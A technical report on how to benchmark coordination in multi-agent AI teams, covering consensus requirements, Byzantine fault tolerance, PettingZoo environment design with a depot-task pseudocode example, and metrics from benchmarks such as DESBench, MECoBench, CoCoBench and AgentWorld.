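# Benchmarking coordination in multi-agent AI: convergence, consensus accuracy, message load and recovery

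## What it means to measure coordination

A multi-agent system is a group of AI programs that work on one task together. Each program, called an agent, observes, decides and acts separately, even if all of them run on the same underlying model. Some agents learn their behavior by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Others are large language models, which work together by writing messages to one another. Coordination is whatever the agents do to fit their separate decisions together, such as sharing what they know or dividing the work so that no two do the same part. A coordination benchmark is a standard set of tasks and metrics for measuring how well agents coordinate.

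A run is one execution of a task by a team, ending when the team finishes or time runs out. Researchers use the run as the unit they count in their statistics. Many benchmarks divide a run into rounds, and in each round every agent may read its messages, decide what to do and send messages. The topology is the pattern of which agents can message which others. If every agent can message every other, information reaches the whole team in one step, whereas in a ring, where each agent has only two neighbors, it has to pass from one agent to the next.

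### Why a task score is not enough

The usual way to score a team is to check whether it finished the task, but a team can do that with hardly any coordination. In *AgentWorld*, a benchmark set in an online role-playing game, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point to the plainest case, where one agent does all the work while the others idle. They therefore trace each success backward and calculate the share of all actions that helped cause it.

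*Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) measured how far partners relied on each other's actions in Overcooked, a cooking game in which players share a kitchen. Reliance was low even for AI agents known for earning high rewards in the game. Earlier researchers had taken those rewards as a sign that an agent cooperates with its partner.

A team's score can also depend mostly on one member. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) tested teams whose members keep private information. Replacing the lead agent changed the scores significantly, while replacing the specialists under the same lead produced about as many wins as losses. The graders looked only at the finished documents, so a longer document earned more points whatever the other agents had done, and false claims about availability did not lower the team's score.

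The opposite failure is just as easy to miss. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided data among language-model agents and found that they often shared enough information but failed to combine it into the right answer. If a benchmark records only that a team failed, it doesn't distinguish this problem from a lack of communication, although the two need different fixes.

For reinforcement learning, *Coordination Matters* (2026) distinguishes a team's outcome from how its agents interact. A policy π is the rule by which a team chooses its actions, and O(π) is its outcome, such as total reward. Two policies are outcome-similar when |O(π₁) − O(π₂)| ≤ ε for some small tolerance ε. A separate list of measurements, D(π), describes how the agents interacted, and outcome-similar policies may still differ widely on it. Neither O nor D fully describes the team, so a benchmark should report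 both.

### Eight agents and four depots

The difference shows in a small task where eight agents keep the stock records of four depots, A to D. Each agent holds one eighth of the records and cannot see the rest. Within ten rounds, all eight must name the depot with the most stock. The invented figures below give the units of stock in each agent's share.

| Agent | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
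| 1 | 10 | 14 | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 18 | 11 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | 17 | 12 |
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| 8 | 16 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| Total | 85 | 95 | 112 | 80 |

The right answer is C, but no agent can know that from its own share. B leads in the shares of agents 1 to 4, A leads in agent 8's, and C leads only in those of agents 5, 6 and 7. If each agent names the leader in its own share and the team adopts the most common name, all eight will settle on the wrong answer, B. To reach C, they have to exchange their figures and add them up.

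Ten rounds are plenty for the agents to share their figures and add them up. If every agent can write to every other, each sends its four figures in round one and adds up all the figures in round two. In a ring, the figures from the far side arrive in round five. The arithmetic is trivial, so a team that still disagrees in round ten has failed at coordination.

Silo-Bench contains tasks of the same form. In one, a program divides random integers equally among the agents, and every agent must then report a result that depends on the whole set.

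### Agreement, validity and liveness

Computer scientists were studying problems of this kind long before language models existed. They call it the consensus problem: several processes, some of them possibly faulty, must settle on one value. The demands on a consensus procedure fit on a single slide of the University of Rochester's *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus*, a lecture on a classic theorem in the field. Applied to agents under a time limit, they are these:

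- Agreement: all honest agents end with the same answer.
- Validity: the agreed answer is one the rules allow, for example a value that some honest agent proposed at the start.
- Liveness: the team reaches a decision before the time limit instead of stalling. The older literature usually writes "termination".

In the depot task, each agent's first choice serves as its proposal. If seven agents finish on C and one on B, the team violates agreement. If all eight finish on D, they agree but violate validity, because nobody proposed D. If all eight finish on B in round three, they meet all the classical requirements, but their answer is wrong. When the true answer is known, a benchmark also needs to require correctness, which means that the agreed answer matches the true one.

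Agents can pass a consensus test without coordinating if the test has no validity condition. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) note that a procedure could reach agreement trivially by always choosing 0, and they exclude this by requiring that both 0 and 1 be possible decisions. Some current tests still allow it. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language-model teams, counts its consensus task as solved when all agents announce the same value, 0 or 1, so agents that all answer 0 by default would pass without any useful exchange.

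*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses a stricter test. Its honest agents start from random numbers between 0 and 50 and must converge on one of those starting numbers. The paper records valid consensus, invalid consensus and no consensus as separate outcomes. No number is better than another, so the test doesn't measure whether agents choose a correct answer. The "consensus rates" from the two benchmarks are not comparable with each other, and neither corresponds to the share of depot runs that end on C.

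Liveness is the requirement that theory shows is hardest to guarantee. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson studied asynchronous systems, in which messages can take any length of time and processes share no clock. They proved that no procedure can guarantee a decision in such a system if even one process may stop without notice. A process waiting for a message cannot tell whether the sender has stopped or is slow. The proof starts from a state in which two decisions are still possible and shows that some order of message deliveries keeps both possible forever.

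Benchmarks avoid this theorem by dividing runs into rounds. A message that has not arrived by the end of a round is treated as missing, and a time limit lets researchers count endless waiting as a failure. Berdoz and colleagues, for example, allow 50 rounds and stop a run early if two-thirds of all agents vote to stop. A team in the real world may have no common clock, so a good liveness score in a round-based benchmark is rather weak evidence of how the same team would behave there.

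### Byzantine agents

A silent agent is a fairly mild fault because it tells nobody anything false. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) deals with a worse kind. Several generals have surrounded an enemy city and can communicate only by messenger. Some of them may be traitors, who can do anything they wish. The loyal generals must all decide on the same plan, and a small number of traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. The paper calls this last condition "hard to formalize" because it requires defining a bad plan. That is easy in the depot task, where a bad plan is any answer except C.

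A Byzantine agent is one that may behave in any way, including lying, to spoil the group's result.

Such an agent is so damaging because it can tell different colleagues different things. Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, then hears from Lieutenant 2 that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. Because the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, if Lieutenant 2 did receive "retreat", he has to retreat. So no procedure can prevent a traitorous commander from making two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

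Lamport and colleagues extended this argument to larger groups and showed that a group needs at least 3m + 1 members to withstand m traitors. A team of eight can therefore withstand two Byzantine agents but not three. The bound holds for ordinary messages, whose content the sender fully controls. With unforgeable signatures, the problem is solvable for any number of traitors.

In the depot task, a single lie can split the team if the other agents believe it. Suppose agent 5 swaps its figures for B and C when it writes to half of the team. Those agents compute 104 units for B and 103 for C, and name B. The rest receive the true figures and name C. The agents will notice the lie only if they compare what agent 5 told each of them.

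Judging a benchmark by this theory requires care. The 3m + 1 bound means that a suitable procedure exists, but language-model agents may not follow one. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that they can fail to agree even with far fewer attackers than the bound allows. The attackers in a test may also be weaker than the word "attacker" suggests. In the test by Berdoz and colleagues, attackers must send the same message to everyone, so they cannot tell different agents different things, as traitors do in the story of the generals.

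### From single agents to teams

Benchmarks for learning agents come from a different tradition. In 2016 the AI company OpenAI released Gym, a toolkit that gave researchers one common interface to many simulated worlds, or environments. The agent submits an action, and the environment returns an observation, a reward and a signal for whether the episode is over. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) described an interface for one agent and listed the multi-agent setting under future work. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020) supplied a counterpart for many agents, which act in turn. Terry and colleagues argued that the lack of a standard had forced researchers to rewrite their learning code for each new environment. Both libraries standardized the environment and its rewards but left researchers to decide what else to measure about the teamwork.

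Agents built on language models can discuss a task in ordinary words and attempt it without special training. AgentsNet tested them on five problems from distributed computing, including consensus and the election of a single leader. In 2026, Silo-Bench split the data among the agents and measured how densely they communicated, Berdoz and colleagues introduced Byzantine agents, and AgentWorld added longer tasks with specialized roles. *DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) distributed software tools across a network in which each agent knew only its neighbors, and scored task success, quality of collaboration and efficiency separately.

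### Two meanings of convergence

The word "convergence" has had two meanings since the two traditions met. In reinforcement learning, it usually means that further training no longer changes an algorithm's performance much. Brockman and colleagues suggest counting the training episodes until average performance passes a threshold, such as 90% of what a heavily trained agent achieves.

In this report, as in work on consensus, convergence means that the members of a team settle on an answer within a single run. Convergence time is the number of rounds until the agents agree and stay agreed. If all eight depot agents name C from round four to the end, their convergence time is four. Practice episodes before the run don't count towards it. A fully trained team may still stall in a particular run, so a smooth training curve can't replace the count of rounds.

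### Team sizes in tests and in use

Most benchmarks test teams of 2 to 100 agents. Grötschla and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing multi-agent benchmarks covered at most 2 to 5. That claim is a little too strong, since Shu and colleagues list older simulations with 25 and 64 agents, though they mark both as lacking quantitative evaluation. Grötschla and colleagues' own main set uses 4 to 16 agents, with further trials of up to 100, and Silo-Bench uses 2 to 100. The AgentWorld simulator can hold 1,000 agents, but its tasks use 3 to 20, and 45 of the 100 main tasks need only three. DecArena, from November 2026, is the exception, with experiments on up to 1,000 agents.

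Teams of agents are now much larger. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group with on the order of 10,000 agents working at once solved this famous problem about the motion of fluids. The group reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. The effort took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, the units of text that a language model writes. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, on the Euler equations, in about 50 hours.

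*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one lead agent and 999 helper agents at Anthropic reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (October 2026) describes thousands of agents working in parallel on brain-cell data, though agents working in parallel don't necessarily need to coordinate much.

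The proofs are correct, so these teams earned the highest possible task score. The totals do not show how many of the 10,000 agents contributed to the solution or how many of the messages were needed. Anthropic's first attempts at the Fermat proof show that these questions matter in practice. Those attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Tests on teams of three or twenty agents may never trigger that kind of failure.

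For a team of any size, a benchmark should report whether the agents agreed, what they agreed on, and whether it was true. It should also report how many rounds, messages and tokens they used, and how all of these results change when an agent leaves the team or lies.

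## Building an environment on a common interface

Agents connect to an environment through an interface, a fixed set of function calls. PettingZoo's interface is widely used for teams in reinforcement learning, and it also works for language models. It lets agents act one at a time or all at once. The Farama Foundation, a nonprofit, maintains PettingZoo along with other open-source software for reinforcement learning.

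### Acting one at a time

PettingZoo's default is the agent environment cycle. As the Farama Foundation's *AEC API* describes it, a turn goes like this:

1. The environment selects an agent.
2. That agent receives its observation, its reward and two flags that show whether its part in the run is over.
3. The agent returns one action.
4. The environment updates immediately and selects the next agent.

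An agent can also earn rewards from other agents' moves while it waits for its turn. The environment therefore gives the agent the total reward it has earned since its last turn. It also records the rewards from the latest step separately, which helps researchers trace which move earned what.

The two flags are termination, which means that the task has ended for that agent, and truncation, which usually means that a time limit cut it off. PettingZoo had a single "done" flag until October 2022, according to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes*. Having separate flags helps measure liveness because they can distinguish a team that reached a decision from one that stalled until the time limit.

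### Acting together

In the parallel interface, all agents act on observations from the same moment. The environment takes one dictionary containing every agent's action. It returns five dictionaries, which the Farama Foundation's *Parallel API* lists as observations, rewards, terminations, truncations and extra information. This fits the depot task, in which all eight agents read, decide and send in each round.

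Some environments also provide a global view of the state for training methods that use central information. No agent in a coordination test should see it. In the depot task, it would contain all 32 stock figures, so any agent could work out the answer alone.

Terry and colleagues proved that every game in one form has an equivalent in the other, so the choice of form doesn't limit which tasks a researcher can build. It does affect how easy it is to make mistakes. PettingZoo includes wrappers that convert between the two forms, but a turn-based environment can be converted only if it updates once, at the end of each cycle.

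### Bugs that simultaneous moves had hidden

A computer usually processes "simultaneous" actions one after another, and the order can change the result. Terry and colleagues found a bug of this kind, unnoticed for years, in an open-source version of Cleanup, a game in which agents clean a river so that apples will grow. Each agent fires a cleaning beam that stops at the first dirty tile it hits. Suppose two agents fire in the same step at a near tile and a far one. If agent 1's beam cleans the near tile, agent 2's beam passes over it and cleans the far tile too. If the two agents swap labels but keep their positions and actions, the far tile stays dirty.

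The other example is Pursuit, in which eight agents surround 30 randomly moving targets. The program moved the pursuers, then moved the targets, then checked for captures. A surrounded target could therefore move away before the pursuers earned their reward. This order was a legitimate design choice, but it added random noise to the reward, and the parallel interface hid the noise by returning all rewards as one sum. Swapping two lines of code fixed the problem. Over four training runs, one learning algorithm then earned 22% more reward on average, and a second earned 16% more.

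Terry and colleagues argue that taking turns prevents the first kind of bug, because each agent sees the results of earlier moves before it acts. That is true, but turns can also distort a coordination test. Suppose the depot agents stand in a ring, act in numerical order and receive messages immediately. Agent 1 writes to agent 2, who adds its own figures and writes to agent 3, and so on around the ring. Agent 8 has the complete data before round one ends, and every agent can name C in round two. If messages arrive only at the start of the next round, the agents can't all name C until round five. They are no better at coordinating in the first case, so a benchmark should hold all messages until the round ends.

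### Large teams and changing teams

Terry and colleagues expect PettingZoo to slow down meaningfully in games with significantly more than 10,000 agents, because it steps through them one by one in Python. OpenAI's team for the Navier–Stokes problem had about that many agents. The slowdown matters a great deal in reinforcement learning, where training may take millions of steps, but probably less for language models, since a single model reply takes far longer than the function calls around it.

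Agents can leave or join during a run, which is called churn. The Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* describes how an agent leaves a turn-based environment. The environment marks the agent as terminated and gives it one last turn, in which its only permitted action is "None". The Farama Foundation's source code then deletes the agent from the list of active agents and from every dictionary, including the one that holds its rewards. Before this deletion, the log has to record anything a researcher will want to know about the agent later.

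To add an agent, the environment appends its name to the same list and dictionaries. The name must already be on a second list, which contains every agent that could ever appear and cannot change during or between runs. A depot environment that may need replacements should therefore declare, for example, 12 names and start with eight agents. Free-range-zoo, the suite behind the MOASEI competitions, is designed for teams that change in this way.

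Removing an agent is a poor way to simulate a crash, because PettingZoo records the removal and the environment can report it to the other agents. When an agent crashes, it stops sending messages and the others have to work out why. To test that case, the environment should keep the agent on the active list and discard its output.

### Turns, rounds or events

A benchmark designer has three main options for timing, including turn-taking and synchronous rounds. Turn-taking suits tasks that already have turns, such as card games. Synchronous rounds suit consensus tasks because all agents act on equally recent information and the number of rounds directly measures convergence time. AgentsNet and the test by Berdoz and colleagues both use rounds.

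In an event-driven environment, the clock jumps to the next event, such as a delivery or a breakdown, and the environment calls on only the agents that have a decision to make. *When Does Hierarchy Help?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of this kind called DESBench, which simulates a factory with a plant manager at the top, several areas below and work cells in each area. Jobs arrive, machines fail, and full storage areas block the work behind them, so one agent's choice can cause trouble for another much later.

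DESBench keeps the factory and the jobs fixed and changes only how the agents organize themselves:

- Centralized: the plant agent assigns each piece of work directly to a cell, which cannot refuse.
- Hierarchical: the plant chooses an area and the area chooses a cell. Cells cannot refuse, and problems go back up the chain.
- Heterarchical: cells bid for work through a mediator and may turn it down.
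- Holonic: the chain of command remains, but cells may refuse. The area then tries its other cells before it turns to the plant.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen-3.5, each in two software frameworks, on a factory with five areas and 12 cells. Each of the six combinations completed 30 runs of ten jobs. The table gives the lowest and highest average among the six. Most violations are periods when the factory exceeded its energy or carbon limits.

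| Organization | Finishing time | Jobs finished | Violations | Messages | Runs cut short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 74–78 | 9.4–10.0 | 31–33 | 115–120 | 0–7% |
| Hierarchical | 58–67 | 7.7–9.7 | 45–57 | 105–118 | 7–37% |
| Heterarchical | 62–69 | 8.6–10.0 | 51–58 | 243–471 | 0–27% |
| Holonic | 26–58 | 2.8–9.0 | 5–51 | 64–119 | 27–100% |

Centralized teams were slow but nearly always finished. Hierarchical teams were faster and sent about as many messages, but the message count doesn't capture all the computation they used. They made 173 to 196 decisions per run, compared with 115 to 120 for centralized teams, and nearly every decision required a call to a language model.

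Some holonic teams finished only about three jobs, which may be why holonic teams appear to be the fastest and to break the fewest limits. A factory that does little work uses little energy. Wang and colleagues give this warning about the finishing times but credit the low violations to cautious local control. Their results for Gemini-3-Flash seem inconsistent with that explanation, because its holonic teams finished nine jobs and had 51 violations, about as many violations as its hierarchical teams.

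Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of organization usually matters more than the model. That holds for centralized teams, whose results hardly differ between models, but much less for other teams. To show how much communication bidding takes, they cite a figure of 471 messages, which comes from GPT-5.4 alone. The other two models sent about 245, still twice as many as under central control.

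DESBench also requires agents to reply with the number of one legal action and forbids them from writing out any reasoning, which may affect these results. The factory's clock stops while a model decides, so a slow reply does not delay the schedule. DESBench records the real running time separately.

Synchronous rounds are the better choice for the depot task because the task has no physical process that runs on its own, and round counts are easier to compare between teams than event counts.

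### What the established game suites test

A researcher may not need a new environment if an existing suite tests the right skill. Four suites come up often:

- Hanabi is a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints, so they have to infer what a partner meant by each one.
- The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) gives each agent one unit in a battle and a limited view of the field. Its successor, SMACv2, varies the units and starting positions, because agents could win some of the original battles with a memorized sequence of moves.
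- Overcooked often pairs an agent with a partner it has not trained with.
- Melting Pot, from Google DeepMind, places trained agents among unfamiliar ones, often in games where an individual's interests conflict with the group's.

All four suites remain useful for studying learned behavior, but a high reward does not prove teamwork, as *Who is Helping Whom?* showed for Overcooked. None requires a team to report a shared answer that a grader could compare with the truth, so none can measure consensus accuracy. Only Hanabi makes explicit communication central to its rules.

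Their upkeep also varies. PettingZoo's version of Hanabi has run on code from OpenSpiel, a better-tested game library, since August 2023. SMAC and SMACv2 are available through the parallel interface, but *Third-Party Environments* warns that the Farama Foundation does not maintain these packages and cannot guarantee that they work. In April 2026, PettingZoo dropped the Multi-Particle Environments, a popular set of simple movement and communication tasks, which are now a separate package called MPE2.

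Scores from before and after such changes may not be comparable. In May 2023, for example, PettingZoo changed the reward in one of the particle tasks and how all of them calculate movement. If a paper names the task but not the software version, readers cannot tell which rules applied.

### Connecting language models

A language model reads and writes text, so it needs an adapter, a small program that turns observations into prompts and replies into actions. The Farama Foundation's *LangChain* tutorial shows a basic one. The adapter gives the model the rules, adds each new observation to a running history and searches the model's reply for an action. Each agent has its own history, even if all agents use the same model. The history grows every turn, so the model has to read more tokens each time.

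PettingZoo has no built-in message channel, so the designer has to make messages part of the actions and observations. A few rules keep the channel fair:

- The environment enforces the topology. An instruction in the prompt to write only to neighbors is not enough, because a model may ignore it.
- All messages arrive at the start of the next round.
- Every message has the same maximum length.
- The environment adds the sender's name, so that no agent can pose as another. The 3m + 1 bound of Lamport and colleagues assumes that recipients know who sent each message.

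The adapter also has to handle replies it cannot use. The tutorial's version tries twice and then picks a random action. That is a bad rule for the depot task because a random choice among four depots is right a quarter of the time, so a broken agent would get credit for lucky guesses.

The retry catches replies that contain no number but still accepts numbers that stand for illegal actions. In the tutorial's poker example, a model chose an action that was not available at that point, and the game ended with that player losing. An adapter should therefore check both the format and the legality of a reply.

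When an agent gives a bad reply, ARC Prize, which runs a single-agent benchmark, suggests recording it and, as one fallback, repeating the previous action. DESBench discards an illegal reply, uses a simple safe rule to decide instead, and logs the source of the decision. On the 12-cell factory, the rule was used fewer than two times per run on average, so the results reflect the models' choices.

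For the depot task, a sensible rule is to retry once with the error message included. If the retry also fails, the agent sends nothing and keeps its previous answer. The log should record the failure and the tokens used in both attempts.

### Fixed seeds

Random numbers determine the stock figures and perhaps the order of messages. A seed is a starting number that makes a program produce the same random sequence each time. PettingZoo takes the seed when the environment resets. Some of its documentation still mentions a separate seeding function, but the May 2023 release removed that function.

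The Farama Foundation's *Testing Environments* describes a check that runs two copies of an environment with the same seed and compares the results. The check should run for many steps, because in some environments the copies diverge only late in a run. Even the rock-paper-scissors program in the foundation's *Environment Creation*, which developers use as a template, was not properly reproducible until a correction in April 2025.

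Using separate seeds for the task data and the faults lets a researcher give two teams the same figures and crash the same agent in the same round. No environment seed controls a language model, though, and a model on a remote server may answer the same prompt differently even at its most predictable setting. Researchers should save every prompt and reply so others can replay a run without calling the model again.

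### What the log must contain

A researcher can calculate a new measure from an old log, but only if the log contains the necessary facts. These are the minimum for the measures in the rest of this report:

| Record | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Start of run | Seeds, software and model versions, topology, each agent's data, correct answer | Repeating the run, correctness |
| Message | Round, sender, intended recipients, actual recipients, length in tokens, text | Message load, conflicting claims |
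| Answer | Round, agent, current answer, even if unchanged | Convergence, agreement, validity |
| Reply | Tokens read and written, whether the reply was valid, retried or replaced | Cost, technical failures |
| Membership | Round, agent, whether it left, joined or fell silent | Recovery |
| Fault | Faulty agent, type of fault, first round affected | Separating honest agents from faulty ones |

The environment should collect the current answers privately. If every agent could see them, the team could use them to broadcast information without adding to the message count. The environment must also hide the faulty agent's identity from the honest agents.

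A message's intended and actual recipients can differ because an agent may leave before the message arrives. The message text matters most when an agent lies. For example, if agent 5 changes its figures for half of the team, it sends two messages in the same round with different recipients and different numbers.

### The depot environment in pseudocode

The sketch below follows the parallel interface. It leaves out the adapter, which has already checked and retried the replies.

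```
class DepotEnvironment:
    possible_agents = 1 to 12            # eight starters, four reserves

    reset(seed, plan):                   # plan lists faults and team changes
        agents = 1 to 8
        share  = random stock figures for each agent, using seed
        truth  = depot with the largest total (draw again if tied)
        answer = None for each agent
        inbox  = empty for each agent
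        round  = 0
        log START(seed, versions, topology, share, truth)
        log FAULT(agent, type, first_round) for each fault in plan
        return each agent's own share and inbox

    step(actions):
        round = round + 1
        outbox = empty
        for each agent a in agents:
            reply = actions[a]
            if reply is valid:
                answer[a] = reply.answer
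                if a is not silenced by plan:
                    add (a, recipients, text) to outbox
                    for each message the topology allows
            log ANSWER(round, a, answer[a])
            log REPLY(round, a, tokens_read, tokens_written, status)

        for each change in plan for this round:
            mark the leaver as terminated, or
            add a reserve with the share it takes over
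            log MEMBERSHIP(round, agent, change)

        clear all inboxes
        for each (sender, recipients, text) in outbox:
            received = recipients still in the team
            put (sender, text) in the inbox of each
            log MESSAGE(round, sender, recipients, received,
                        length(text), text)

        finished = (round == 10)
        reward   = 1 if finished and all honest agents name truth, else 0
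        prepare the five dictionaries, with truncation = finished
        remove leavers from agents (everyone, if finished)
        return the five dictionaries
```

Every run lasts ten rounds, even if all agents agree earlier, because stopping at the first agreement would make it impossible to tell whether the agreement lasts. Every run therefore ends in truncation, so liveness has to be measured from the logged answers.

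Suppose all eight agents can write to one another and each sends its figures to everyone in round one. They have read no messages yet, so their answers are their own proposals. Four answer B, three answer C and one answers A. The validity check requires these values. The log also contains eight messages from that round, each with seven recipients. From round two onward, all eight answers are C, so the convergence time is two.

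## Embodied simulators and what they add

Unlike the depot agents, which only read, calculate and write, an embodied agent has a position in a simulated space, such as a kitchen or a grid, and has to move around to do its work. Moving takes time, so a message may be out of date before its reader can act on it. Each agent sees only part of the space, and two agents can block each other's path or reach for the same cup. In some simulators a message reaches only nearby agents, so the topology changes as they move.

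Agents with bodies can also coordinate without words. If one agent sees another heading for the fridge, it can go to the stove instead. The log should therefore record every agent's position and actions as well as its messages.

*CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines when a task ties agents together in this way. Let F(u, s) be whether action u is possible in state s, how much it helps and its cost. The actions of agents i and j are coupled if F(uᵢ, s) ≠ F(uᵢ, s′), where s′ is the state after agent j has acted. For example, if one agent closes a cabinet while another is carrying a plate to it, the second agent can no longer put the plate in. The depot agents, by contrast, can change only what their colleagues know.

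### Household and robot simulators

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) uses the Habitat simulator to create 100,000 household tasks for a robot and a human partner. Some tasks leave the pair free to divide the work. Others fix the order of the steps or the position of objects, or include work that the robot cannot do, such as washing dishes. When the benchmark appeared, language models solved 30% of the tasks and people solved 93%. Two models working separately needed 1.3 times as many steps as one model alone, because they tracked each other poorly and did unnecessary work. Those models are long out of date, but the comparison shows that adding an agent can slow the work down.

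Other early benchmarks also used small teams. In TDW-MAT, built on the ThreeDWorld simulator, pairs of agents transport food and household objects. In C-WAH, pairs do chores in VirtualHome, and in RoCoBench, two or three robot arms handle objects on a table.

Researchers have since extended several of these. *LLawCo* (2026) adds messages to PARTNR, and *CollabBench* (2026) provides multiplayer versions of C-WAH and Overcooked. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) measures coordination in PARTNR in more detail, for example by how much of an agent's replanning happens after its partner has finished. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*MECoBench*, 2026) and Chen and colleagues built new benchmarks for larger teams.

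| Benchmark | Simulator | Agents | Coordination measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDW-MAT | ThreeDWorld | 2 | Overall result only |
| C-WAH | VirtualHome | 2 | Overall result only |
| RoCoBench | Tabletop robot arms | 2–3 | Overall result only |
| PARTNR | Habitat | 2 | Unnecessary effort, work taken over from the partner |
| MECoBench | VirtualHome | 1–5 | Division of labor, conflicting actions, failed handovers |
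| CoCoBench | AI2-THOR | 2–4 | A separate score for each of four coordination problems |

MECoBench has 192 cases. In half of them the agents can go anywhere, and in the other half each has its own rooms, so the team has to pass objects along. The division-of-labor score for n agents is

D = (1 − Σsᵢ²) / (1 − 1/n),

where sᵢ is agent i's share of the completed subgoals. If one agent completes three subgoals and its partner one, D = (1 − 0.75² − 0.25²) / 0.5 = 0.75. The score is 0 if one agent does everything and 1 if the split is even.

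Adding a second agent helped most models, but performance fell again in larger teams. Liu and colleagues attribute this to coordination overhead. As evidence, they report that duplicate grabs, in which agents go for the same object, rose to 57.4% in one model's teams of five. The step budget may also have contributed. Each team shares 60 steps, so agents in a team of five get only 12 each, which may be too few for a long trip.

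CoCoBench builds each of its 897 tasks around one problem and scores that problem separately:

| Problem | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing work | Putting several objects away in parallel | min(1, M\*/M) |
| Keeping order | Closing a cabinet only when everything is inside | p(1 − v/n) |
| Sharing a tool | Slicing food with one knife | (1 − c/a) × min(1, M\*/L) |
| Handing over | Passing objects across a table | 1 − min(1, (o + w)/h) |

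M is the team's finishing time, and M\* is that of a reference plan. There are n steps whose order matters, v is the number of those that break the rules, and p drops from 1 to 0.5 if any action was illegal. For tool sharing, a is the number of attempts to take the tool, c is the number of collisions in those attempts, and L is the number of steps the agents use. For handovers, o is the number of times suppliers overfill the table, w is the number of times receivers wait at an empty one, and h is the number of successful handovers. A team that collides once in four attempts and takes 12 steps instead of nine scores 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56 for tool sharing.

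GPT-5.6-sol had the best overall success rate, 84.8%. It completed 94.2% of the handover tasks but only 57.3% of those that required dividing work. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, completed 95.0% of the tasks that required dividing work but none of the handovers. An overall average therefore doesn't show how much a model's success can vary between types of task.

The scores also need to be read alongside the success rates. Cosmos3-Nano-16B completed 1.7% of the knife tasks yet scored 0.86 on them, because a team can avoid collisions without slicing the food. By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 63.1% of all runs but followed a legal plan in only 47.2%.

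### Tracing useful actions in AgentWorld

AgentWorld's agents have bodies in a two-dimensional game world of 1,056 by 768 tiles. Each has its own role, skills, items and starting place. In one task, eight agents spread over three regions gather wood and ore so that one of them can make a pickaxe. The agents take turns, and each uses one of 13 tools per round. Chat is one of these tools, so an agent that sends a message can't do anything else that round. Teams have 25 to 55 rounds, depending on the task, and a program then checks the result.

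Shu and colleagues call their measure causal collaboration effectiveness. It represents a run as a graph in which each action is a point, with an arrow from one action to another if the first helped make the second possible. An action counts as contributing if it directly achieved the goal or if a chain of arrows leads from it to an action that did. The score is the number of contributing actions divided by the total number of actions, or 0 if the run failed.

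GPT-4.1, a language model, draws the arrows. It first picks out S, then works backward through the rounds and marks each action that enabled one already marked. It is told to include any action that was even somewhat helpful, so the score is an upper limit.

One AgentWorld task requires a magic staff. A log makes four sticks, and a staff takes five sticks and a bead, which the wizard already has. In this invented run, a check mark shows each contributing action:

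| Round | Lumberjack | Woodworker | Wizard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cuts two logs ✓ | Asks for logs ✓ | Looks around |
| 2 | Gives the logs to the woodworker ✓ | Makes four sticks ✓ | Asks for sticks |
| 3 | Cuts another log | Makes four more sticks ✓ | Waits |
| 4 | Cuts another log | Gives the wizard five sticks ✓ | Makes the staff ✓ |

Making the staff is the only action in S. It depended on the five sticks, which depended on both rounds of stick-making, which depended on the first two logs. If the woodworker's request prompted the lumberjack to hand over those logs, the request also counts, and the score is 7 of 12 actions, or 58%. If the lumberjack would have handed them over anyway, the request doesn't count, and the score is 50%. In a real run of this task, 12 of 27 actions contributed, or 44%.

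The same calculation for each agent gives 50% for the lumberjack, 100% for the woodworker and 25% for the wizard. The recipe leaves the wizard with little to do until the sticks arrive, so its low figure doesn't necessarily mean it is a poor teammate. The measure is therefore better for comparing teams on the same task than for comparing results across tasks.

| Model | Success rate | Score, all tasks | Score, successful tasks |
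|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 0.609 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.571 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.125 | 0.625 |

Shu and colleagues conclude that fewer than a third of actions contributed even for the best model, and that DeepSeek wasted nearly 88% of its actions. These figures are misleading because they are averages over all tasks, with every failed run counted as zero. In successful runs, more than half of the actions contributed for every model. Dividing DeepSeek's average of 0.125 by its success rate gives 0.625 for successful runs, which is higher than Gemini's figure. Because the average over all tasks mostly repeats the success rate, a benchmark should report the score for successful runs separately.

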